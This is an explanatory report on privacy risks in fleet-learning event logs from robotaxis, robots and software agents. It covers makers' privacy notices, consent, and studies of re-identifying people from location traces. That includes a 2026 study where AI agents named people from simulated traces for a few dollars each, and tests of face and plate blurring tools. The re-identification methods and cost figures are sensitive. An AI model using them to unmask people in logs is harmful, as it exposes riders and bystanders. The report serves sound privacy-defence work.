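# Privacy risks of fleet learning from the event logs of autonomous vehicles, robots and software agents

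## What fleets record, and who is in the records

Fleet learning uses data that many machines record while in use to improve the software they share. Makers of robotaxis, driver-assistance cars and robots all use some form of it. The data comes from event logs, which record what a machine's sensors detected, what its software decided and what the machine then did. A machine often saves such a log because something went wrong, such as a collision or a hard stop. Software agents, the AI programs that carry out computer tasks for a user, produce similar records called session logs.

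Vehicles and robots work around people, in places such as streets and kitchens, so their logs record people too. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked late for a cyclist needs the cyclist's position and speed, but not the cyclist's name. De-identification is any processing meant to break the link between data and the people in it, whether or not it succeeds. Re-identification is linking the data back to a particular person. How well de-identification prevents re-identification depends on what the machine recorded and what the person looking at the record already knows.

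### The fleet learning loop

Fleet learning starts with a trigger on the machine. Some triggers are events, such as the collisions, software failures and service requests that Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives as examples. Others are small machine-learning models. Karpathy's patent application, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a neural network that processes sensor data and a separate classifier that scores the network's intermediate result. The system uses that score to decide whether to transmit any of the data. Engineers can use such a classifier to find examples their training set lacks, such as tyres lying on the road. People can also be the trigger. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, a rider who uses the emergency stop creates a safety event, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers service logs, including raw sensor data,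 that customers send in from their four-legged robots.

Once the trigger fires, the machine saves and uploads an event clip, the short stretch of video, sensor data and position around the event. People or software then label the clip, marking, for example, which shape is a cyclist, which line is the edge of the lane, and where the car should have slowed. In Waymo's early days people did much of this work. Automatic labelling can now do a lot more of it, according to a talk by Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov that the data-labelling company Scale AI wrote up. A Tesla patent, quoted in CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Patent Reveals Tesla’s Vision For Making Its Cars More Intiutive* (2021), describes one method. Software works out the right answer from a series of recordings and attaches it to a single one of them. For example, a lane line that is faint at 50 metres is obvious a few seconds later, when the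 car has reached it, so the software can use the later images to label the earlier one.

Engineers retrain the model on the labelled clips, test the result and send the new version to every machine over the air. Waymo (2025) describes its system as a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance. In August, Waymo (2026) said that the Critic detects undesirable driving on the road as well as in simulation. Engineers also use logs to build tests. To demonstrate its World Model, which generates simulated driving scenes, Waymo (2026) started with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and had the model generate what came next as camera and lidar images (lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light). One clip can therefore end up in a fault report, a training set and a test scene, and deleting it from one does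 not remove it from the other two.

Because triggers pick out unusual moments, they also pick out the ones that witnesses remember and local newspapers report. A car that stopped suddenly in front of a fallen cyclist is easier to single out than a car driving in midday traffic, which looks like thousands of others.

### What the makers tell the people they record

In its privacy policy, updated on 25 August 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo (2026) tells riders that it films the cabin during trips and records sound there only during calls with support staff or when the rider switches the microphones on. It collects the pick-up point, drop-off point and route, and keeps the trip history with the rider's name while the account is open. Outside cameras film the surroundings, and outside microphones pick up sirens, with safeguards designed to limit how much human speech they capture.

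The policy covers training only in general phrases about research and improving products. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* also list product improvement among the uses of the cabin cameras. When Gizmodo asked about a leaked draft of an app page, Waymo was more direct, saying that it uses the data, among other things, to train models for safety, and that it was developing a way for riders to opt out. The choices Waymo lists at the top of the August 2026 policy include deleting the account and limiting the phone's location data, but not opting out of training.

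Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* divides camera recordings into two kinds. "Safety event" recordings are clips of up to 30 seconds that the car captures automatically in a collision or similar event. Tesla links them to the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to each vehicle, and they may include the time and place. "Fleet learning" recordings also last up to 30 seconds, but they come from the outside cameras and leave the car only if the owner has opted in. Tesla calls these anonymous. In its robotaxis, Tesla links safety recordings to the rider's account instead of the VIN. It offers riders an opt-in for cabin video and sound but describes none for fleet learning from the outside cameras. For early-access riders, Tesla collects cabin video and sound by default.

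By "anonymous", Tesla means that it does not link the clip to the customer or the car. This promise covers identifiers, not what the footage shows. Tesla's robotaxi notice says that the analytics a rider opts in to may include trip and route details and video clips, and that this information does not identify the rider. Research reported by The Drive gives reason to doubt that claim. The researchers analysed Tesla trip logs and found that a random ID number, which could last for weeks, had replaced the VIN. Anyone holding those logs could in theory link everything that one car had sent.

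Data collection in homes is less well documented. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, for about $20,000. A human operator in a virtual-reality headset still controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported the chief executive as saying that 1X would ask early buyers to let operators look into their homes so that it could collect training data. Yet 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, orders and job applicants, and does not mention video from a robot. The policy of Ecovacs, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, is more explicit. It lets the company collect a map of the house, voice recordings, and photos or videos for research, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024). The company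 may keep recordings that the owner has deleted in the app.

### One clip, field by field

The worked examples from here on use an invented fleet, with round figures to make the arithmetic easy to check. The fleet has 2,000 robotaxis in a city of 100 square kilometres with 1,000 junctions. The cars make 40,000 trips a day, or 20 each, and save 400 event clips a day, or one for every hundred trips. Each clip lasts 30 seconds and shows ten bystanders, so the fleet records 4,000 bystander appearances a day and 1.46 million a year, many of them repeat appearances by the same people. A commuter who rides twice a day on 250 working days should expect to be in about five clips a year.

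In one of the 400 clips, a car with one rider brakes hard at a junction at 08:14 on a Tuesday because a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, and the rider calls support. A direct identifier is a field that names a person or machine by itself, while a quasi-identifier can do so only in combination with other fields. The clip's fields sort roughly as follows.

| Field | What this clip holds | Kind |
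|---|---|---|
| Account code | The rider's customer number | Direct identifier |
| Vehicle code | The VIN or a fleet number | Direct identifier of the car |
| Outside video | The pedestrian's face, two number plates, a shopfront | Plates and faces: direct identifiers; clothing and surroundings: quasi-identifiers |
| Cabin video | The rider's face and bag | Face: direct identifier; bag: quasi-identifier |
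| Sound | The rider's call to support | Direct identifier if anyone gives a name; otherwise the voice is a quasi-identifier |
| Time | 08:14:05 to 08:14:35, with the date | Quasi-identifier |
| Position | A trace of 300 points, ten a second | Quasi-identifier |
| Lidar and radar | Distances and outlines of people and vehicles | Mostly the rest |
| Speed, braking, steering | The hard stop and the seconds around it | The rest, when software is driving |
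| Software version | The release the car was running | The rest, unless only a handful of cars run it |
| Trigger code | "Hard braking" | The rest |

A trace, in the position row, is a time-stamped series of positions of one vehicle, robot, phone or person. Some of the other entries are debatable. It is safer to treat a face as a direct identifier, because a neighbour can recognise it and face-search software may be able to as well. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, a notice about camera cars that film public roads for the company and its partners, states without qualification that lidar and radar data cannot identify individuals. That is fairly plausible for a person's outline on its own. However, Uber stores these readings together with location and time, and an outline that leaves a particular front door at 07:50 every morning can identify a person.

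Time and place can single out a clip more easily than they appear to. If every clip comes from a junction, and clips are spread evenly and at random across junctions and hours, each junction yields an average of λ = 0.4 clips a day. When a junction has at least one clip on a given day, the chance that it has exactly one is λ/(e^λ − 1), or about 81%. For a single hour, λ is 0.4/24 and the chance is 99%. So if a person who knows only the junction and the hour searches the day's clips and finds a match, it will nearly always be the only one. Real clips would cluster at bad junctions in the rush hour, where the chance would be lower.

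Waymo and Uber can already find footage of a person from a place, date and time, without needing a name. A member of the public in the UK who thinks a Waymo car filmed them can submit these details in a form, and Waymo will send about 30 seconds of blurred video. Waymo warns applicants that precision about all three is critical. Uber asks for the same details.

### Who agreed to it

The rider in the 08:14 clip at least opened an account and accepted the terms, but the legal basis for using a rider's data is often something other than consent. To use European riders' camera data for research, Waymo relies on consent where the law requires it and otherwise on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law. It lets a company process personal data without asking, provided its interest outweighs those of the people concerned. A friend in the next seat may never have opened an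 account. Tesla tells riders who share cabin sound that they are responsible for confirming that the other occupants consent.

Private owners have the clearest control, at least over fleet learning, which Tesla owners can turn on or off from the touchscreen. Tesla offers no such setting for the safety recordings. An owner who objects to them can ask Tesla to deactivate the car's connectivity, but then loses over-the-air updates and many other features.

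Waymo, Uber and Tesla film passers-by without their consent and justify it on the ground of legitimate interests. Uber also leaves faces unblurred in its training data because, it says, eye contact or a quick turn of the head helps software predict whether a pedestrian will cross. That is a serious reason, and it means that the most identifying part of the picture is also a useful one. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) lists rights of access and deletion for people filmed by its test cars, but adds that these rights may be limited because Tesla does not collect the data in a way that lets it identify anyone. Passers-by cannot check that claim, and the forms that Waymo and Uber provide suggest that a company can often find the right footage when it tries.

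Two Chicago residents have sued the delivery robot companies Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, alleging that the robots scanned customers' faces and hands without consent, linked the scans to names and addresses, and supplied them for AI training. Both companies deny the allegations and describe their data as navigational, according to Neely (2026), in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

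The logs also record remote operators and support staff, through the commands they send and, on support calls, their voices. The makers write their privacy notices for customers and passers-by, so whatever an operator has agreed to is presumably in an employment contract. In the home, 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual who places the order, and only that individual consents to the privacy policy. A partner, a child or a visiting plumber is not a party to that agreement. 1X offers no-go zones and can blur people in the room so that the operator cannot see them, but the stored recording may still show them unblurred.

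### Who might try to identify them

Privacy engineers use the word "adversary" for anyone who might attempt re-identification, lawfully or not. The risk an adversary poses depends mostly on the information that person already has.

A curious employee may have access to nearly everything a fleet records. Labellers watch the footage, and an engineer who can open the trip history can look up who was in the car. Uber's answer is to limit internal access tightly, which is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

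The recipient of shared data usually lacks the operator's customer records but may have records of its own. Companies use contracts to restrict what recipients do with the data. Uber bars its partners from identifying or profiling anyone in the footage, and Tesla forbids those who receive data at a customer's request from trying to re-identify people from anonymised or aggregated data. These clauses let the company sue a recipient that breaks them, but they don't make people in the data any harder to identify.

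Unlike a partner, a buyer of the whole company can get the logs and the customer records together. Waymo, Tesla and 1X all reserve the right to pass on personal data in a merger or sale. A thief or a leaker may also get both. According to the Mozilla Foundation, a whistleblower gave a German newspaper more than 100 gigabytes of confidential Tesla files in 2023, including customer and employee data. Outsiders can also get in by accident. Fortune (2025) lists a story about a man who gained access to thousands of robot vacuums this way.

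An authority with a court order has the most power, because it can compel the operator to produce the clip and the trip record and to match them. Waymo, Tesla and 1X say they disclose data in response to legal demands.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

In pseudonymised data, codes replace the direct identifiers, but anyone who holds the key or enough outside information can link the data back to people. Data is anonymous if nobody can be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used. "De-identified" can refer to either kind, or to a failed attempt at either, so a reader can learn little from the word alone. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, is a stricter standard for published statistics, but it does not apply to raw clips.

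The 08:14 clip shows how hard it is to make pseudonymised data anonymous. If the operator deletes the rider's account code, the vehicle code and the time still lead to the rider, because the trip history records who was in which car. If the operator deletes the vehicle code as well, the position and time still lead to the rider, because only one car was standing at that spot at that second. The trip history works as a key, although nobody designed it as one. As long as the operator keeps it, a clip with an exact time and place remains pseudonymised in the operator's hands, even if it is labelled anonymous. A thief who has the clips but not the trip history needs outside knowledge to identify the rider, such as a photograph, a news report or familiarity with a colleague's habits.

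What a trace reveals also depends on the kind of machine that made it. A robotaxi in the example fleet makes 20 trips a day, mostly for different people, and returns to a depot between shifts. Over three weeks, the depot is the place that stands out in the records under its vehicle code. A single trip can still identify a rider, because it often starts or ends at their home. A private car, by contrast, spends most nights at the same address, and its trace records the movements of one household. Three weeks of records under one random ID, like the one The Drive described, would show where that household lives, works and takes its children to school.

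In a robotaxi fleet, the rider code is a greater privacy risk than the vehicle code, because each car's log mixes trips from many households. If the operator keeps the same rider code on all of a commuter's 500 trips a year, it recreates the household trace that sharing the car had broken up. A household robot stays at one address, so a single recorded position is enough to identify the home.

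## Testing whether location traces can be linked to people

An operator that has removed names and account codes from its traces still has to test whether the traces can be linked to people. Most researchers who test this count how many traces in a file match a few places and times that an outsider might know. This requires only the file, so they can test millions of people's traces at once. A few have gone further and tried to name the person behind each trace. Their results were poor until *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), which used AI agents.

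### Counting matches

Uniqueness is the share of people in a dataset whom p known points single out. A point is a place and a time, such as a particular square kilometre between 08:00 and 09:00. To measure uniqueness, a tester takes one person's trace, draws p points from it at random and counts the traces in the file that contain all p. If there is only one, that person is unique. The tester repeats this for many people and calculates:

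uniqueness(p) = people with exactly one match ÷ people tested

The percentage depends on p, the size of the cells and time slots, and the number of people in the file, so it means little without these details.

In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues tested the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four location points singled out 95% of them. Narayanan and Felten (2014) note in *No silver bullet* that two points were enough for more than half, and that those two are likely to be home and work.

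People are only slightly harder to single out in a larger location dataset. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the effect of size on three months of phone records from a million people, with places accurate to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the full million.

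A statistical model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. It was based on three patterns in the data: when people use their phones, how much they use them, and how they divide their time among places. A minimum that does not depend on the model comes from extending the decline in uniqueness observed at one million people in a straight line. The line must end up below the true figure because each person added to a file lowers uniqueness by less than the one before. For four points, the line falls by about 1.3 percentage points per extra million people and reaches 22% at 60 million. For five points, it falls only to 87%.

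The 93% figure depends on the model's inputs. When Farzanehfar and colleagues varied those inputs for a dataset of 20 million, the lowest four-point result was 43%. They compare their 22% figure with the 5% re-identification risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. That comparison assumes that being unique means being identified, which their critics dispute.

### Unique in the file or in the population

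Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, objects to treating the share of unique records in a dataset as a re-identification rate. In slides published by the Future of Privacy Forum (2016), he faults researchers for confusing uniqueness in a sample with uniqueness in the whole population and with the ability to link a unique record to an identity. A person's record may be unique in a sample but match that of someone outside it.

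In another study by de Montjoye and colleagues, four card purchases were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million bank customers. Khaled El Emam, a health data specialist at the University of Ottawa, responded in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He assumed that the customers were a 5% sample of 22 million adults and simulated such a population. He found that 90% of people could be unique within the sample even if less than 1% were unique within the population.

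If every person in a population has exactly one double, nobody is unique. But in a 5% sample, each sampled person's double has a 95% chance of being missing, so about 95% of the sample will look unique.

The weak point of El Emam's method is that its simulated people are either unique or half of an identical pair. Farzanehfar and colleagues showed that this always produces the lowest possible estimate of uniqueness in the population. They also checked the method against real data on a million people, using a sample of 200,000 in which two points singled out 86%. If a share α of the million is unique and everyone else has one double, the share who appear unique in a 20% sample should be α + 0.8(1 − α). Setting that equal to 0.86 gives α = 0.3, so the method predicts that 30% of the million are unique, but the real figure was about 70%.

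El Emam was right that a sample can exaggerate uniqueness, but his method makes location data look much safer than it is. A fleet operator testing its own traces can avoid relying on a sample, because it has every trip and can count matches across all its riders. It should group the trips by rider code, not by vehicle. The difference between uniqueness in a sample and uniqueness among all riders matters again when the operator shares only some of its records, as it does with event clips.

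### From a trace to a name

A unique trace identifies someone only if another source connects its places to that person. Home and work are the most useful places for this. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge measured how many people share each combination of home and work, using synthetic US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers. The bureau designed the data to preserve the real pattern of where people live and work.

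When home and workplace were both known to the census block, often a single city block, the median worker was the only one with that pair of locations. When they were known to the census tract, which is about the size of a ZIP code, the median worker was one of 21 with the same pair, and when they were known only to the county, one of 34,980. About 1,500 workers live in a typical tract, so learning the work tract as well as the home tract narrows the possible matches from about 1,500 people to about 21. For 5% of workers, no one else had the same pair of tracts.

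Golle and Partridge did not try to name anyone. They assumed that if a home and workplace pair belongs to only one person, someone will eventually identify that person. They acknowledged that this was a cautious assumption, since there may be no directory that lists people by home and workplace.

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried to identify drivers from their location traces. He lent GPS receivers to Microsoft employees and adult members of their families, and used at least two weeks of driving data from each of 172 people. He tested four ways of estimating where a driver lived, then searched a free online directory for the name of the person at that location. The most accurate method used the last stop of each day and came within 61 metres of the driver's home in half the cases. But the best methods correctly named only nine of the 172 drivers (5.2%), and the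 worst named two.

Most of the failures to identify drivers came from the poor directory and map data available in 2007. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, only 33% were listed under the driver's name, and 43% were not in the directory at all. The nine drivers he identified, out of 172, were therefore about 16% of those the directory could have named. The software that turned coordinates into street addresses was also often wrong, and 13% of the drivers lived in buildings with several homes, where the location of a parked car does little to identify the driver's home.

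### What an attacker has to know

Such failures supported the case that re-identification is harder than computer scientists suggest. In *De-identification Protocols* (2014), Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and El Emam pointed out that the 2013 phone study had not re-identified anyone or tried to. They argued that putting names to properly de-identified records takes highly skilled experts and a lot of time and money.

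Others doubted that an attacker would know four points. Luk Arbuckle, who has worked with El Emam, wrote in INFORMS's *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015) that he could barely remember his own purchases from the previous week, let alone anyone else's from three months earlier. Barth-Jones, El Emam, Bambauer and colleagues wrote in a letter to *Science*, *Assessing data intrusion threats* (2015), that the card study had not shown how an attacker could reliably get this information for any given customer.

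In their reply, de Montjoye and Pentland listed places an attacker could get this information: social media check-ins, a shop's loyalty scheme, phone apps that record location, and what an acquaintance knows about the customer. They also rejected the assumption that an attacker cannot know whether a person is in the file. A colleague often knows which bank someone uses, or that they take a robotaxi to work.

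People can also use their own records to find those of someone they know. *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, Nikolov and Papernot's submission to the Canadian government, describes this for transit cards. Two trips are usually enough for a passenger to find their own card in the data. They can then look for other cards used on trips they took with a co-worker, such as the bus home or a ride to a work event, and more often than not only one card fits. A robotaxi rider could do much the same after sharing a few rides with a colleague, if the data kept a separate code for each passenger.

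The two camps also disagree about whether anyone can calculate the risk. Narayanan and Felten say that the share of people who can be re-identified depends on what other datasets an attacker has at the time, so it is not a property of the data. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, reply that statistical agencies have estimated such probabilities for decades and that showing an attack on one record does not prove it will work on the rest. They cite a review that found 14 known re-identification attacks, only two of them on data de-identified to an existing standard, both with very low success rates.

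That defence covers data that someone has coarsened or otherwise treated, but not a raw trace with a code in place of a name. Arbuckle calls replacing names with codes "masking" and agrees that it leaves people at serious risk. So for the traces in an operator's own logs, the sceptics can argue only that attackers lack the information or skill to exploit them.

### The 2026 test with AI agents

Thees and colleagues tested that argument on 43 people in Switzerland who had agreed to let researchers try to identify them from their home and work addresses. The researchers did not screen participants for online visibility. For each person, they simulated three weeks of phone positions clustered around the person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. They added invented leisure stops, gaps and errors to make the traces resemble those that commercial data brokers sell.

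A chain of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on each trace without human help. The agents estimated where the person lived and worked, checked what kind of building the home was in, and searched public sources for someone who matched. They could not contact anyone, use fake profiles or see the true answers. They were meant to stop without naming anyone if the evidence was too weak.

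The researchers also searched the web themselves to judge how far public sources could identify each participant. They concluded that 25 could be named and that two could be traced only to a household. They found too little evidence to do either for the other 16.

| What public sources allowed | Agents gave a name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
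| A household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, which is 72% of the 25 people who could be named and 42% of all 43. For two of the seven they missed, the agents had found the right name but judged the evidence too weak. For two others they had identified the right household, which revealed the surname.

Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes. The 43 attempts cost about $96 in total, or a little over $5 per correct name, and finished within a day with four running at a time. At the same price, running the agents on the traces of 10,000 regular robotaxi riders would cost about $22,400.

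Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. The improvement is large with either denominator: 42% for Thees and colleagues against Krumm's 5% as a share of everyone studied, or 72% against roughly 16% as a share of people whom the reference sources could have named. The second comparison is only approximate, because Krumm counted people listed in one directory, while Thees and colleagues searched the whole web.

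The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the public. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval around 72% would run from about 52% to 86%. But they were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), and 32 of the 43 had a LinkedIn profile. In a set of slides, Barth-Jones criticises re-identification studies for not using random samples, and that criticism applies here.

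The traces were also simulated, with every home cluster centred on the right address. Real positions may be noisier, but they would include real leisure stops, which could help an attacker. The agents relied on a Swiss register of buildings that has no equivalent in some countries, and other models might refuse the task. The researchers ran each case only once and did not measure how long a human investigator would have taken.

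Shared buildings protected some of the 43 participants. The agents needed unusually strong evidence to choose one resident of a building with more than one household, and 22 participants lived in such buildings. People listed in a public residential register were easier to name than people with little presence online. So the sceptics are still right that an attacker needs other information to match the trace against, and there was too little of it for 16 participants.

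Their argument about cost and skill has held up much less well. Building the system took some expertise, but each further target cost a few dollars and needed no human attention. That also matters legally, because the test in European law is which means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used. Whether someone is unique in the population matters less here too, because the agents used the trace to find an address and a workplace and then looked for a person who had both, rather than comparing one dataset with another.

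Naming the wrong person can also do harm. One of the 19 names was wrong, and an attacker could not have known which.

### Pickups in the example fleet

A robotaxi operator usually has records of each rider's trips rather than three weeks of continuous positions. The simplest trip record is a pickup place and time. Suppose the example fleet publishes its pickups without any codes, rounding places to 500-metre cells and times to quarter-hours. *YJMob100K*, a dataset of 100,000 Japanese phone users, uses the same cell size.

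The city's 100 square kilometres contain 400 cells, and a day has 96 quarter-hours, so there are 400 × 96 = 38,400 bins. With 40,000 trips a day, each bin holds an average of 1.04 trips. If pickups are spread evenly and at random, the chance that a given trip is the only one in its bin is about e^−1.04, or 35%. A neighbour who saw someone get into a robotaxi at about eight o'clock would therefore find a single matching record about a third of the time.

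Adding the destination cell multiplies the number of bins by 400, to 15.36 million, and lowers the average to 0.0026 trips per bin. The chance that a trip is alone in its bin rises to 99.7%, so the combined fields single out almost every trip in the city, even though each field looks harmless by itself.

Real pickups cluster around stations, offices and bars. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that assuming places or times are evenly distributed overstates uniqueness, as it does here. Suppose half of all pickups fall in the busiest tenth of the bins, half of all drop-offs fall in the busiest tenth of the cells, and drop-offs are independent of pickups.

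| Trips | Alone by pickup bin | Alone by pickup bin and destination |
|---|---|---|
| All trips, evenly spread | 35% | 99.7% |
| All trips, clustered | 28% | 98% |
| Clustered, pickup in a busy bin | 0.5% | 96% |
| Clustered, pickup in a quiet bin | 56% | 99.6% |

Clustered pickups lower average exposure by protecting people in busy places. Someone who leaves a quiet suburb at five in the morning is more exposed than average, so an operator should report results for quiet bins separately. Destinations also cluster, sometimes together with pickups. If sixty people travel from a stadium to the same station within fifteen minutes, none of their trips is unique, even when both the pickup and the destination are known.

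Keeping a rider code makes riders much easier to identify, because an attacker can combine trips from different days. For example, an attacker might know one of a rider's pickups on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. The Tuesday bin contains about one other trip. If the other riders took two trips a day at random, the chance that another rider in the Tuesday bin also shared the Wednesday bin would be about 1 in 18,000.

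Commuters, however, tend to repeat their trips. If both pickups are from the same cell at the same time of the morning, and each of the other riders has a 50% chance of repeating Tuesday's trip, the chance that another rider matches both pickups is about 41%. A second pickup from somewhere unusual, such as a clinic across town, would nearly always identify the rider. The large studies draw their points at random from each trace, so an attacker who knows only a person's routine may be less likely to identify them than the studies' figures suggest.

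A trip can be unique in the file without identifying the rider. An attacker who starts with a known person, as the neighbour does, learns where that person went. An attacker who starts with only the file needs a home address or something equally identifying to name the rider. A commuter's trips would reveal a home address if they were recorded under a single rider code.

### A 30-second clip and a whole trip

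An event clip covers far less of a journey. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 330 metres in 30 seconds, so the clip usually fits within one or two cells. Its 300 positions are no more useful than a single point to an outsider who knows only roughly where people were. The positions show neither end of the trip unless the event happened at the kerb where the rider got in or out.

Suppose a contractor receives the day's 400 clips, each labelled only with a cell and a quarter-hour, and knows roughly when a colleague rode through a certain cell. As in the earlier search by junction and hour, a clip that matches that cell and time will nearly always be the only one. But it may not be the colleague's. If each trip passes through ten cells, about ten other trips went through the same cell in the same quarter-hour, and any of them could have produced the clip. The chance that the contractor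 has the right one is about 9%. The clip is unique in the file but not among the trips it could have come from, which is the distinction Barth-Jones draws.

The answer changes if the colleague complained about the hard stop at the office, because the contractor then knows that the colleague's trip is in the file and that the only clip in the bin must show it. De Montjoye and Pentland made the same point about bank customers.

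A fixed rider code would link the clips of the commuter who appears in about five a year, giving five places and times from five different journeys. That is one more point than the 2013 study needed, although an attacker would have to know where the commuter was at those particular moments.

Removing the code may not protect pedestrians whom the sensors track closely. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that an observer could link precise tracks of the same person by how fast the person walks, turns and stops, even if the labels change. The researchers ran simulations with real pedestrian traces and measured how long a shared track stayed within 30 centimetres of the true path. Without added noise, the longest such stretch averaged about five seconds. They did not test whether anyone could recognise a walker from one recording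 to the next, and they say their measures do not show whether anyone could be named. This particular risk is small for a robotaxi's rider because the software decides how the car moves.

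## Removing identity from video, sound and vehicle signals

After an operator deletes a clip's coordinates, the clip may still contain a pedestrian's face, a rider's call to support and a detailed record of how the car moved. To remove identity from the clip, the operator also has to find faces and number plates and blur or replace them, deal with recorded speech, remove device identifiers, and have someone check a sample of the results.

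### Finding faces and number plates

Anonymization software can hide only what it detects. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared their own tool, FM-Anonymize, with four openly available ones. They tested the tools on their own driving footage, with 349 faces and 610 plates marked by hand, and on PP4AV, a public test set of driving images with 3,597 faces and 7,787 plates. They counted a face or plate as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of the box around it.

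| Tool | Faces, own footage | Plates, own footage | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| deface (faces only) | 96.6% | – | 15.9% | – |
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 34.9% | 2.7% | 34.5% |

Some of the very low face scores on PP4AV come from partial coverage. The boxes in that set enclose the whole head, and deface found 85% of the faces but covered enough of only 16%. The other tools also ran at their default settings, which don't suit every job. Lowering EgoBlur's detection threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raised its face score on the researchers' footage from 43% to 60%, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 148.

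FM-Anonymize does better partly because it searches the full frame of each image, then two overlapping tiles, then an enlarged view of each vehicle. Without the enlarged views, it protected only 81.5% of plates in the researchers' footage. *InFlux++* (2026) describes a similar approach for video with a lot of zooming, in which a face detector runs at three resolutions because a single resolution misses some faces.

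Many of the remaining misses are less serious than the percentages suggest. FM-Anonymize failed to protect 80 faces in PP4AV. By its own estimate, 58 of them were under eight pixels across, a size it skips on purpose. Another 12 were turned away from the camera and three were labelling errors, which leaves seven real failures, or 0.2% of all faces. The size limit is based on evidence that people can't recognise strangers from so few pixels. Buettner and colleagues say the limit does not guarantee protection from acquaintances or face-recognition software.

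### Blurring and replacing

Heavy blurring works well against face recognition. In one test, Buettner and colleagues gave an attacker the original frames and used face-recognition software to match faces in the blurred footage to the originals. The software correctly matched about half of lightly blurred faces. With the heavier blur that FM-Anonymize applies, it correctly matched 4.0% of faces in their footage and 3.3% in PP4AV, including faces the tool had missed. FM-Anonymize fills license plates with solid white instead, because software might recover a blurred plate by combining several frames.

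Blurring removes some of the information a car needs. *Study on the Technical Evaluation of De-Identification Procedures for Personal Data* (Rannenberg, Pape and colleagues, 2021), written for the German car industry, lists gait, walking and viewing direction, and facial features among the data a car uses to predict a pedestrian's path.

Blurring harms model performance more on some tasks than on others. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) found that blurring faces made little or no difference to models trained to outline objects in two driving datasets. It badly hurt models trained to locate points on the body in COCO, a general photo collection where faces are more prominent. Blurring whole bodies severely hurt performance in every dataset.

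Buettner and colleagues measured the loss on their own footage by running a pose model before and after blurring heads or replacing them with synthetic ones. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the model's output on the original images, points on the head scored 22 after blurring and 70 after replacement. The estimated head direction moved by a median of 5.4 degrees after blurring and 3.3 degrees after replacement. With either error, a system could probably still tell whether someone is facing the car. But the researchers did not measure where the eyes were looking, and eye contact is one of Uber's reasons for leaving faces unblurred.

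A realistic synthetic face can still reveal who the person is. *LDFA* (2023) proposed synthetic faces for driving data because models trained on blurred images learn that people have blurred faces. When Buettner and colleagues reproduced the method, an attacker matched 65% of faces in their footage and 79% in the PP4AV dataset to the originals. Faces that the method missed explain only part of this result. Their own generator starts from an already blurred head and never receives the original face, and the attacker matched about 6% of faces when it was used. Because Buettner and colleagues reproduced the rival method themselves, the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

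An operator could also use software to measure head direction and body pose in the original clip, save the measurements as labels and then blur the face. This would keep the information engineers already know they need, but a later model could not learn a new facial cue from the blurred images.

### What remains around a blurred face

Blurring the face of the pedestrian in the 08:14 clip leaves their coat, build and walk visible. *ReGenHuman* (2026) notes that software can match people by clothing, tattoos and background even when the face is perfectly hidden. In tests on people in modest clothing, *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that comparing whole bodies worked better than comparing faces, and that adding faces to the body comparison slightly lowered accuracy.

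Anonymising more than the face makes people harder to identify. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a system for anonymising street images cut correct matches from 62.4% to 16.9%. It keeps people's pose and build so that the images stay useful, but acquaintances may still recognise them by these features.

A low score can also mean that the attacker's software was poorly suited to cleaned images. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies bystanders filmed by smart glasses, therefore also tests recognisers adapted to the protected images. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) uses separate attackers for clothing, faces and gait, and another trained to ignore clothing. It takes the images to be matched from the first 40% of a clip and the candidates from the last 40%, so the attackers must recognise a person at a different moment. An operator could use these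 methods to test its own clips.

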